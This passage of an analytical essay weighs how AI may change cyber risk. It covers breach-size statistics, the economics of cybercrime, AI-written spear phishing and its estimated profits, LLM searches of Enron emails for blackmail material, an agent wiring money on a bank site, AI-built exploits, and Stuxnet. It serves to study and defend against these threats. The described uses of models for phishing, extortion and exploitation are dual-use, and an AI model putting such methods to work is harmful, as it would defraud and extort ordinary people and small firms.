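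These gaps don't put the count of catastrophes in doubt, because nobody could overlook one, but they matter more for near misses. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) recommends studying near misses as nuclear engineers do. The 2011 tsunami in Japan hit two nuclear plants at Fukushima. The Daini plant kept one outside power line and avoided a complete blackout, while Daiichi lost all its power and melted down. A list of accidents would count Daini as a success, although it may have avoided a meltdown only by luck.

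Computer security has had at least one similar escape. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that someone had hidden in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. The backdoor had not yet reached most users. Nobody knows how many such cases there have been, so we can't tell how much of the clean record is due to luck.

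### Thirty-eight years without a catastrophe

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance, *p*, of happening every year. The chance of getting through the 38 years from the Morris worm to 2026 without one is (1 − *p*)³⁸, which equals 5% when *p* is about 7.6%. At any higher risk, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so 7.6% is the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk. If the risk were that high, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten years would be 1 − 0.924¹⁰, or about 55%.

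The same formula gives the results for other levels of risk.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 38 years without a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 1% |
| 1% | 68% | 10% |
| 2% | 46% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 7.6% | 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 2% | 65% |

The record is strong evidence against the gloomiest forecasts, since 38 years without a catastrophe are about 37 times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as they are if it is 10%. But the record barely helps to choose between 1% and 0.1%, since both make 38 such years likely. That difference matters a great deal, because a yearly risk of 1% means about a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade, while 0.1% means about a 1% chance.

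The 55% figure follows from assuming the highest steady risk that the record does not clearly rule out. It is therefore not a forecast, and a risk of zero fits the record even better.

A forecast has to start with an assumption about the risk and then adjust it to the record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under his rule, after *n* years without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through another *m* years is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1). With *n* = 38 and *m* = 10, that is 39/49, which leaves about a 20% chance of a catastrophe in the next decade.

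Laplace's starting point is hard to defend here because it implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on risks close to 0 and 1 and gives about 11% for the decade. Changing the prior nearly halves the estimate, even though the choice of prior has nothing to do with computers.

The estimates also depend on when the count begins. In 1988 the internet was so small that no attack on it could have harmed a whole country for years. Counting only the last 20 years, when far more depended on networks, raises the upper bound to about 14% a year and Laplace's figure for the decade to 32%.

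All these calculations assume that the next ten years will be like the past ones. If the yearly risk has been 0.5% and AI is about to make it ten times as high, the record so far looks exactly as it would if AI made no difference. Tabarrok's argument adds to the bare count of years, because conditions changed enormously during that time and there was still no catastrophe. That is some reason to think the next change will not bring one either, provided it resembles the earlier ones.

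### Why the largest loss so far is a poor guide

The sizes of ordinary incidents are more informative than their number because they show how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger. Losses from hacking have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total. Researchers often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. In this distribution, the chance that an incident is larger than *x* is (*u*/*x*)^α, where *u* is the smallest size the formula covers. A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. If α is 0.7, incidents ten times as large are only about five times as rare.

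The number of incidents then strongly affects the size of the largest loss. Out of *n* incidents, about *n*(*u*/*x*)^α will be larger than *x*. The largest is typically near the size at which this number falls to one, which is *u* × *n*^(1/α). With α at 0.7, ten times as many incidents make the typical largest loss 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times as large. If α were 2, it would only roughly triple.

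So AI could produce much larger disasters by making attacks more common, even if it made no single attack more dangerous. If ordinary attacks became ten times as common and the pattern held, the worst one would typically be 27 times as large. Twenty-seven times the White House estimate of NotPetya's damage is $270 billion, or a little over 0.2% of world output.

With the same exponent, an incident that breaks the record has a one in five chance of being more than ten times as large as the old record. Whenever α is below 1, the distribution also has no finite average. The average recorded loss therefore tends to keep rising as more incidents occur, because eventually one is far larger than the rest.

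### Have breaches become larger?

The value of 0.7 comes from *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008). They studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, and measured each by the number of records exposed. For breaches of more than about 70,000 records, they found an exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. The exponent was about the same throughout the period and across companies, universities, governments and medical institutions. With an exponent this low, the total number of exposed records grows faster than the number of breaches. The internet can therefore seem increasingly dangerous even when the distribution of breach sizes stays the same.

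Edwards and colleagues studied 2,253 American data breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no increase in their size or frequency, even among breaches of 500,000 records or more. The security company Symantec had reported a large jump in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, which came to 282% after a correction to one case. When Edwards and colleagues simulated breaches with no underlying trend, a jump that large occurred between one year and the next 17.6% of the time. They suggest that attackers and defenders may have improved at the same rate, which is close to Tabarrok's view.

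They also found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, fitted the data best. Its tail is still heavy, but the very largest events are rarer than in a Pareto distribution. The two are hard to tell apart because they differ most at sizes with hardly any cases.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, reached a different conclusion. They studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, in any country, between 2007 and 2015. The number per year was stable, but the exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37, so the largest breaches were getting larger. They estimated that no breach could then exceed about 200 million records, and that this ceiling would rise by half over the next five years. They warned, however, that a breach at a company like Facebook might not fit the pattern.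 The Yahoo theft, 15 times as large as the ceiling, had already happened, but nobody had announced it.

The 2019 study by Wheatley and colleagues probably explains part of the disagreement. It covers American breaches up to September 2017 and separates hacking by outsiders from lost laptops, accidental disclosures and theft by insiders. Hacks matter most for the comparison with AI. Those that exposed more than 10,000 records became 8% more frequent each year, and those that exposed more than a million became 19% more frequent. The other kinds of breach showed no clear trend. Edwards and colleagues had grouped hacks with insider theft and card fraud, and their data ended two years earlier.

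Even so, this does not prove that attackers were gaining on defenders. Companies were building much larger databases in those years, and the thefts could have grown for that reason alone.

### From stolen records to money

The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of harm. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of how the cost of a breach rises with its size. By one, a breach with 1,000 times as many records costs about 190 times as much, and by the other, only about 8 times as much. Financial losses could therefore have a lighter tail than the number of stolen records.

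Direct studies of financial losses still find a very heavy tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports exponents between 0.6 and 0.7 from two earlier studies of cyber losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be certain that real data come from a distribution with an infinite average. No loss can exceed the wealth of the world, so the tail must become thinner above some size of loss, but the data don't show what that size is.

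The most recent attempt to project the curve is fairly reassuring. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) collected more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations, using insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They used the number of victims as a stand-in for the total loss. The exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times as large was 5.5 times as rare. From this, they expect a loss of about $200 billion once every 206 years on average. Two natural disasters in the past 20 years have each cost more than that.

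The 206-year figure is very rough. Henderson and colleagues recalculated it on 10,000 resampled versions of their data, and the results had a standard deviation of 621 years. A few very long estimates must have pulled up the average, so most were probably shorter than 206 years. But a log-normal curve fitted the data at least as well and would make huge losses rarer. The researchers also point out that victims react. While NotPetya was spreading, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. Such reactions may stop the largest outbreaks from growing as the curve predicts.

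A more basic problem is that insurance claims reflect past attackers, most of whom wanted money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which most attackers seek profit and cause limited losses, while a few want to destroy a system that everyone depends on. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of these few attacks and succeeds, they cause all of the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes, whatever the profit-seekers do. The paper concludes that the history of cyber incidents is "selected against the systemic scenario". Collecting more ransomware claims would not correct this, because ransomware attackers need their victims to stay in business long enough to pay.

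## Why do most internet users escape harm, and does cheap AI labour change that?

Most internet users neglect basic precautions, yet only a small fraction come to harm each year. Florêncio and Herley, the Microsoft researchers who criticised cybercrime surveys, concluded that most people escape because attacking them would cost a criminal more than it brought in. Much of that cost is human work, such as researching victims and winning their trust, and AI can now do some of this work for a few cents.

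### Why one weak point is not enough

Security experts traditionally picture one determined attacker who tries every possible method against one user. The attacker needs only one method to work, so the user has to block them all. If everyone faced such an attacker, thieves would have emptied nearly every account by now.

There are far too few attackers for this, as Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He counted two billion internet users. Even if there were two million criminals, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, each would have 1,000 users to deal with. They have to attack in bulk or pick their targets, and either way they must make a profit on average:

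E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks. C is the average cost, which includes finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money.

An attack that works on one person can therefore still be unprofitable across many. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank password based on the name of the user's dog. Knowing the name may open an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley rejects the view that criminals' costs are too small to matter, arguing that if attacks were free, criminals would attack everyone all the time and spam would swamp all other traffic.

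Records of real attacks fit this account. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) reasoned that a new exploit takes a lot of skilled work up front, so criminals who attack in bulk should keep using an old one until too few machines are still open to it. Their predictions matched Symantec's data on two million attack signatures. Bulk attackers preferred easy vulnerabilities, rarely used more than one per version of a program, and were slow to adopt new ones. Earlier research they cite found that real attacks used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities.

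### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

An attack is scalable if its cost rises much more slowly than the number of targets. Herley writes this condition as C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Worms meet it, and so does ordinary phishing, in which a criminal sends the same deceptive email to a huge number of people to get them to open a harmful link or give up a password. Scalable attacks reach everyone, but they are easy to notice, so defenders respond and rival criminals copy them.

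An attack that takes separate effort for each target is non-scalable, because its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable because each email uses information about its recipient, which a person had to look up at the time he was writing. That effort is profitable only if the victim is worth much more than the average user. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* therefore concludes that most users never experience most attacks.

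With AI, a spear phishing email costs about five cents to produce, so a criminal can afford to write personally to people who would not have justified half an hour of human work. Spear phishing is still not scalable in the strict sense, because the thousandth email costs as much to produce as the first.

### Finding someone worth attacking

A profitable target is someone who will fall for the attack and whose money the criminal can keep. The simplest plan is to attack everyone and let the profitable targets reveal themselves. Herley shows in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this works only if

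d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of users who are profitable targets, C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If 1% of users are profitable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what an attack costs.

When profitable targets are rarer than that, the criminal has to choose people by visible signs, such as their job or where they live. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is profitable, so d is 0.0001, and that one attack in 20 must succeed to cover the costs. Call this required success rate T, here 0.05. By Bayes' theorem, when d is small,

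chance that a person with the signs is profitable ≈ d × (share of profitable targets with the signs ÷ share of other users with the signs)

This chance must be at least T, so the ratio in brackets must be at least T/d = 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500. The signs must be at least 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else.

Suppose that 100 people in a population of a million are profitable to attack, and that half of them show the signs a criminal uses to choose targets. For the attacks to be profitable overall, no more than about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people can show the same signs. The criminal would then attack 1,050 people and succeed with 50, or one in 21.

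Signs this reliable are hard to find. Herley compares the task with breast cancer screening. After decades of research on very large numbers of cases, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women who have cancer as among those who don't. Criminals have less data, because they need to find many victims before they can work out what victims have in common.

If AI makes each attack so cheap that one success in 200 is enough, T falls to 0.005 and the required factor falls to 50. That is still well above the figure for mammograms, but many more people qualify.

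How many more depends on how well the criminal can tell profitable targets from other users. In one of Herley's examples, the criminal gives every user a score, and a randomly chosen profitable target scores higher than a randomly chosen other user 90% of the time. The scores in each group follow a bell curve. The table applies this example to a million users, 100 of them profitable, and assumes that the criminal attacks everyone whose score meets the required factor.

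| Success rate needed to cover costs | Required factor | People attacked | Profitable targets among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | about 8 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | about 1,100 | about 10 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | about 36,000 | about 51 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 182,000 | about 82 |

In this example, a tenfold fall in the required success rate gives the criminal nearly twenty times as many victims and about 150 times as many failed attempts. The exact numbers depend on the bell curves and leave out competition between criminals and any extra caution among users. But when attacks get cheaper, a profit-seeking criminal will always go further down the list, to people who used to be safe because they were poor prospects.

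The same reasoning explains why email scammers promised a share of a Nigerian fortune, a story most people found ridiculous. Herley argues that the story helped them because each reply led to a long exchange of messages, so they wanted to hear only from people gullible enough to pay in the end. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argue in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the work of persuading people who have already replied is what limits scams, and that a chatbot can hold hundreds or thousands of those conversations at once. A scammer with such a tool can tell a believable story and handle the many replies it attracts from doubtful people.

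### Getting the money out

Even a stolen bank password is worth less than it seems, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Criminals therefore use money mules, who often don't know the money is stolen. The thief transfers money from the victim's account to the mule's, and the mule sends it abroad through a service such as Western Union, in a payment that can't be reversed. When the bank reverses the original transfer, the mule has to make up the loss, so Florêncio and Herley conclude in *Phishing and Money Mules* that the thief has really robbed the mule.

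A mule can make only one or two transfers before payments start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits this business much more than the supply of passwords. Herley thinks this is why stolen bank logins reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the account balance. A Federal Reserve rule also protects American consumers by guaranteeing that they get their money back, as Florêncio and Herley (2011) note in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*.

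That guarantee does not cover everyone. The journalist Brian Krebs objected that the main victims of stolen banking passwords were small and medium-sized businesses, which must bear such losses themselves, according to jabenninghoff's 2012 blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. The theory therefore better explains why consumers escape harm than why small firms do.

Herley's paper is also dated. It came out ten years before UnitedHealth paid its ransom, and it mentions ransomware only as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups. Ransomware avoids the problem of reversible transfers because the victim sends the money, usually in a cryptocurrency that no bank can claw back. In romance and investment scams, victims also send the money themselves. So the limit on cashing out had weakened considerably before criminals had useful AI.

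AI does little to ease what remains of the money-mule bottleneck. A chatbot can write job adverts to attract mules and answer their questions, but every mule still needs a bank account in a real person's name, and banks close accounts that receive stolen money. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. They expect AI to help with some of this work, since legitimate companies are buying tools for the same office tasks, but they found little disruption so far in their data from underground forums.

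### A different ransom for every victim

AI could raise criminal profits most where the victim makes the payment. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, studied how criminals might use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. They start from a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit

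Because that last cost is high, criminals have mostly attacked software with many users and treated all the victims alike. Ransomware gangs, for example, make the same demand of everyone, even people who have backups. Attackers could study one rich victim closely, but they could not afford to do that for millions of people. Carlini and colleagues think LLMs remove this limit, because a model can read each victim's files and find what that person would pay most to keep private.

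They tested the idea on half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron, which have been public for years. For each of 150 employees, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all of that person's emails and told it to describe the people he or she wrote to. The model worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Cheaper models also found more than 600 passwords in the emails, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, with fewer false alarms.

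Cost was the obstacle. The password search cost $60 to $100 with an LLM and $1.50 with the conventional tool, and searching the whole set for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars. The base-rate problem also recurred. When the researchers had a model search a million web images for private financial information, they ended up with 12. At their estimate of one cent per image, each find cost more than $800.

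In a similar test on rarely used software, the researchers used a model to examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It found 19 real vulnerabilities, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the time the researchers spent checking the model's reports. They judged that criminals could not yet make money this way.

These results come from models now well over a year old. Prices matter more here than abilities. Carlini and colleagues note that a small 2024 model was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price. If the blackmail search became cheaper by the same factor, it would cost a few tens of dollars for 150 people. Criminals could then afford to run it on every machine they broke into.

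Another of their experiments shows how much the cash-out problem still matters. They let a model control a session on a bank's website and told it to wire $500 to a specified address. The model made 11 clicks, filled in seven fields and used about $3 worth of computing. But the real bank asks for a second form of confirmation before it pays anyone new, so a thief who could not supply it would have got no money.

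### Does phishing by AI pay?

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report the best-known experiment on AI-written phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each person received one of four kinds of email. The control group got ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email programs let it through. A second group got an email written by human experts. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and wrote a personalised email, either on its own or with a human checking the result.

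In the control group, 12% clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those sent the experts' email, 54% of those sent a fully automated one and 56% of those sent an automated one that a human had checked. Each automated email cost about four cents in computing, while the researchers needed about 34 minutes to research and write one by hand.

Each group had only about 25 people, so these rates are imprecise, and the true figure for the automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The participants had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to look up than strangers. The experiment ended at the click, so it didn't measure how often people went on to lose money.

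In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had to borrow figures from elsewhere to estimate profits from clicks. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136. They used sales rates from legitimate online marketing for the share of clicks that lead to money, with 2.35% as the middle value. The table gives profit per hour after subtracting what the criminal could have earned in an ordinary job, at either the average American wage or the average world wage.

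| Share of clicks that bring in money | Human expert, US wage | Automated, US wage | Human expert, world wage | Automated, world wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the time spent on each email. At the middle rate, an email brings in about $1.70 whoever wrote it, but the model assumes that an expert's email takes 30 minutes and an automated one takes one minute. This assumption favours AI, because the experts wrote a single email, about research jobs for students of any subject, and sent it to their whole group of about 25. Half an hour is then little more than a minute per person. Heiding and colleagues reply that one message will not suit a larger and more varied group. That is reasonable, but their experiment did not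 test it.

They also acknowledge leaving out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which matters a great deal if cashing out is the real limit. If each paying victim takes ten hours of work with mules and accounts, then at the middle rate an hour of automated emailing produces about 0.76 such victims and nearly eight hours of further work. Before subtracting wages, income per hour falls from about $100 to about $12 with AI, and from $3.40 to $2.70 for the human expert. AI still earns more, but by a factor of four instead of 29. Writing emails faster helps less when moving the money makes up more of the work.

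*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Seymour and Tully, whose software picked promising targets on social media and wrote to them about their own interests. Between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked the links. Automated, personalised phishing was possible years before chatbots, so a shortage of persuasive messages was probably not the only thing holding criminals back.

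Newer studies confirm that AI is good at deceiving people, but few measure what people do. The closest to a replication is by Heiding and Lermen (2025), whose AI-written emails fooled 11% of 108 older volunteers. This is far below the earlier 54%, though the participants and emails were different. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated how suspicious emails looked. Those who saw AI-written spear phishing found it less suspicious, on average, than the harmless emails they also saw. People who saw real phishing samples could tell them apart from the harmless emails.

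The 22 participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) also did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in recordings of scam calls, and those with security training did no better. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested how details about a person's workplace affect the credibility of AI phishing messages, but the participants knew the messages were fake and only said what they would do. None of these studies tracked whether a victim went on to pay.

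### Defenders get cheap labour too

AI can also screen incoming mail for phishing. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 363 phishing emails, most written by AI, and it flagged 97% of them. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model.

A filter like that could make the business in the profit table unprofitable. At the middle rate, an automated email brings in about $1.70 on average and costs five cents to make and send. If only 2.75% of the emails reach a reader, average revenue per email sent falls to just under five cents, and the criminal loses money even if the work takes no time. At the highest rate, average revenue would be 16 cents, which still leaves a small profit.

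The filter may not do as well in practice. Claude passed all 18 legitimate emails in the test, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which is probably too high for an office to accept. Results also varied by model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that the researchers had sent to real people. Criminals can also test their drafts on the same models and send only those that aren't flagged.

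Heiding and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short run, because a criminal can start using a new tool immediately, while an organisation has to change its systems and persuade its staff to trust them. This applies less to large providers that filter mail for many customers. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, describes using LLMs to sort phishing messages by features such as false urgency, then training a specialised filter on the results.

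Defenders can also make targets harder to find. In the journal version of his paper, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley suggests that banks create fake accounts to waste attackers' effort, and he notes that scams become less profitable when people who will never pay reply to them. AI makes both tactics cheaper. If a criminal just breaks even by attacking 10,000 promising people to reach 50 profitable ones, adding 10,000 convincing fakes would halve the success rate and make the attacks unprofitable. But wasting a scammer's effort works less well when a chatbot handles the scammer's conversations, because each wasted conversation then costs very little.

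Banks are in the strongest position to protect users because they can act after every other defence has failed. They can delay a first payment to a new recipient, ask for a second confirmation, or freeze an account that suddenly receives money from strangers, and AI can help them decide when to do so. These measures do not stop a victim who is determined to pay a blackmailer in cryptocurrency. Cheap AI labour will therefore probably increase extortion and long-running scams more than thefts from bank accounts, and the new victims are likely to be ordinary people and small firms that were not worth attacking before.

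The theory applies only to attackers who want a profit, as Herley stresses. A spy or saboteur doesn't need money mules, and may value a single target enough to accept almost any cost. AI reduces these attackers' costs too, and a bank's power to reverse payments offers no protection against them.

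## Why have the worst attacks been rare and their damage repairable?

States with hacking units have not caused a catastrophe either, and low profits cannot explain this, because saboteurs are not after money. Andrew Odlyzko and Ciaran Martin give the two fullest explanations. Odlyzko mainly explains why society could repair the damage, and Martin why the most destructive attacks have been rare.

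### How the physical world protects insecure computers

Online systems depend on what Odlyzko calls Humanspace, the world of objects, laws, institutions and personal relationships. He argues that if cyberspace had been independent of governments and physical bodies, as the writer John Perry Barlow declared in 1996, anyone who stole a password or broke an encryption key could have done unlimited damage.

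Odlyzko's best example is the faxed signature, which was easy to forge but which businesses kept accepting while technologists worked on secure digital ones. A single forged fax could seldom do serious harm, because a real deal also involved meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, and the forger would have had to fake those too. Similarly, every electronic voting system in use turned out to have weaknesses, so officials moved towards machines that also produce a paper record for later checks. Odlyzko's general remedy is to slow things down. In a 2007 talk, *Cybersecurity versus human space, and the role of cryptography and security*, he had already recommended "speed bumps" in place of absolute security.

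Attackers also leave traces and make mistakes. Encryption hides what criminals write to each other, but investigators can still learn a lot from who contacts whom and when. A large operation needs more people, for example to launder money, and any of them may slip up or talk. The ransomware gang Conti had dozens of people on its payroll. When its leaders declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, someone with access to its internal chats published tens of thousands of messages, and the gang shut down its brand within months.

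Society also gets regular practice at recovery from accidents. In the essay that Fabius Maximus excerpted, Odlyzko blames most prominent digital disasters on ordinary programming bugs and operating errors. He told Communications of the ACM that restoring a network is similar work whether a solar storm or an enemy brought it down. This is only partly true, because ransomware gangs go after the backups first. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells protection against such attacks, 94% of ransomware victims said the attackers had tried to reach their backups, and 57% of those attempts succeeded.

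Martin's essay for the Blavatnik School of Government puts more weight on who the attackers are. He argues that three things support what he calls the digital security equilibrium: societies do not leave human safety entirely to computers, only a few capable and fairly cautious actors hold the most destructive tools, and defenders can use the same tools as attackers. As an example of the last, he notes that both sides scan the internet for unpatched machines. The result depends on who does it better and on whether the machines' owners act when warned.

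### The work behind Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows how much skill and preparation a destructive attack can take. Siemens controllers ran the plant's centrifuges on a network without an internet connection, so the worm had to travel on USB sticks or contractors' laptops. It used four Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft had not yet patched, and it carried digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies so that Windows would accept it as legitimate. When it reached a controller, it compared the attached equipment with the layout at Natanz and did nothing if they differed.

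Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges slowly. It occasionally changed their speed and then returned it to normal, so that they broke down at a rate that bad manufacturing could explain. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial controllers who analysed the code, found that an earlier version closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the operators a recording of normal readings.

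The attackers therefore needed detailed plans of one secret plant. According to the New York Times, they also tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type in Israel. The security company Symantec traced the project back to at least 2005, five years before the worm's discovery. Despite this effort, Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed only about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months.

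Stuxnet also fits Odlyzko's point about mistakes. The worm escaped from the Iranian plant and spread around the world, which let outsiders study it. He notes that experts attributed it to the United States and Israel partly because of its coding style and variable names.

Many targets are much easier to attack than Natanz. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies found that the hackers behind this campaign had got into such devices using the default password, "1111". Staff switched to manual control and the water kept running. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would have to disable hundreds of utilities for a long time, and would have to learn each one separately because their equipment and layouts differ. In Cormac Herley's terms, this kind of sabotage is non-scalable, and expert labour is its main cost.

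### A state that gets in and waits

In February 2024, American and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The group mostly used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, which are harder to detect than malicious software. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, since many of the victims had little worth spying on.

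The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, calls this situation a "cyberattack overhang". He thinks infrastructure failures are rare much more because potential attackers hold back than because owners have secured their systems. Martin similarly thinks China would no more launch such an attack on a whim than it would start a conventional war with the United States.

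Another possible explanation is that China's planners doubt these intrusions would work. Access to a utility's office network does not guarantee the ability to switch off its pumps, let alone keep them off, and nobody has seen the intrusions tested. Outside observers cannot tell whether China is holding back out of restraint or doubt.

State restraint also has limits. Martin himself blames North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, and calls both reckless. Richard Horne of the National Cyber Security Centre said in April 2026 that most of the UK's most serious incidents now came directly or indirectly from states (Daily Maverick, 2026).

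Russia has held back much less in wartime. In December 2023 its hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million customers lost service. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. Kyivstar restored most services in just over a week. The attackers had months to prepare and no wish to spare the victim, so the limited damage supports Odlyzko's account better than Martin's. The attack still hit only one company, though, and many customers could switch to a rival network.

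### Landing the planes and rebuilding the network

Martin's example of safety without computers is an accidental failure. On 28 August 2023 the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic control received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two places with the same code, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy. The software could not process the duplicate codes and shut down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds.

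Controllers still had radar and radio, so they could guide the planes already in the air. Staff typed in new flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, a small fraction of the normal rate. The air traffic company therefore limited the number of flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Martin writes that nobody suffered even a minor injury.

The manual method kept people safe, but most of the service was lost. That is acceptable in aviation, because a plane on the ground is safe. It works less well for hospitals, which Martin accepts as an exception, and for electricity, because a long power cut is itself dangerous. When hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. A grid with fewer engineers and no manual switches would have been without power for longer.

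Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on luck. The company had recent backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that control which users can access which parts of a network. About 150 of these machines kept copies of one another's data, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that staff eventually found one intact domain controller in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so staff flew the hard drive to London via Nigeria.

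Meanwhile, employees took bookings by hand and over personal messaging accounts. Maersk's chairman later said that shipping volumes fell by only about 20% during the ten days of rebuilding. Manual work kept the company trading, but Maersk could not have rebuilt the network without a surviving copy of the data. The 150 controllers had seemed to back each other up, but they failed together because the same malware could reach all of them.

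### Can AI replace a state's resources?

AI has made it much cheaper to develop exploits, one ingredient of such attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to build an attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Loading a malicious page could have been enough for a user to lose files and saved passwords. The model worked from fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet sent to users, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

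An exploit is only one part of an operation. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That is a strong result for software that anyone can download, but it is far from the reliability needed to disable many utilities at once. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute said it was hard to judge how such systems would do against well-defended networks, according to The Record.

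Martin makes a similar distinction in an interview, Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025). He doubts that AI provides any "magic new tools", but expects it to "massively lower the cost" of quite disruptive attacks. A model can read the manuals for an unfamiliar controller and work out what an intruder has found on a network, though it cannot supply a hall of test centrifuges or an agent with a USB stick. Such help matters more for attacks on ordinary utilities, where the obstacle is the labour of learning each site, than it would have at Natanz.

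The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the danger to defenders is easy to exaggerate. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he points out that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, and that attackers have not transformed their operations though they have had persuasive AI tools for years. This is reassuring about states and top criminal gangs, since AI gives them little they lacked, but less so about everyone else. If skilled teams can already get in anywhere, their small number and their reasons for holding back have done more than defences to keep the worst attacks rare, and AI could increase the number of such teams.

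### How long restricted models stay ahead

AI companies can refuse to sell their best hacking models to strangers, but this protects the public only until someone releases a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Several groups have measured the delay between the two.

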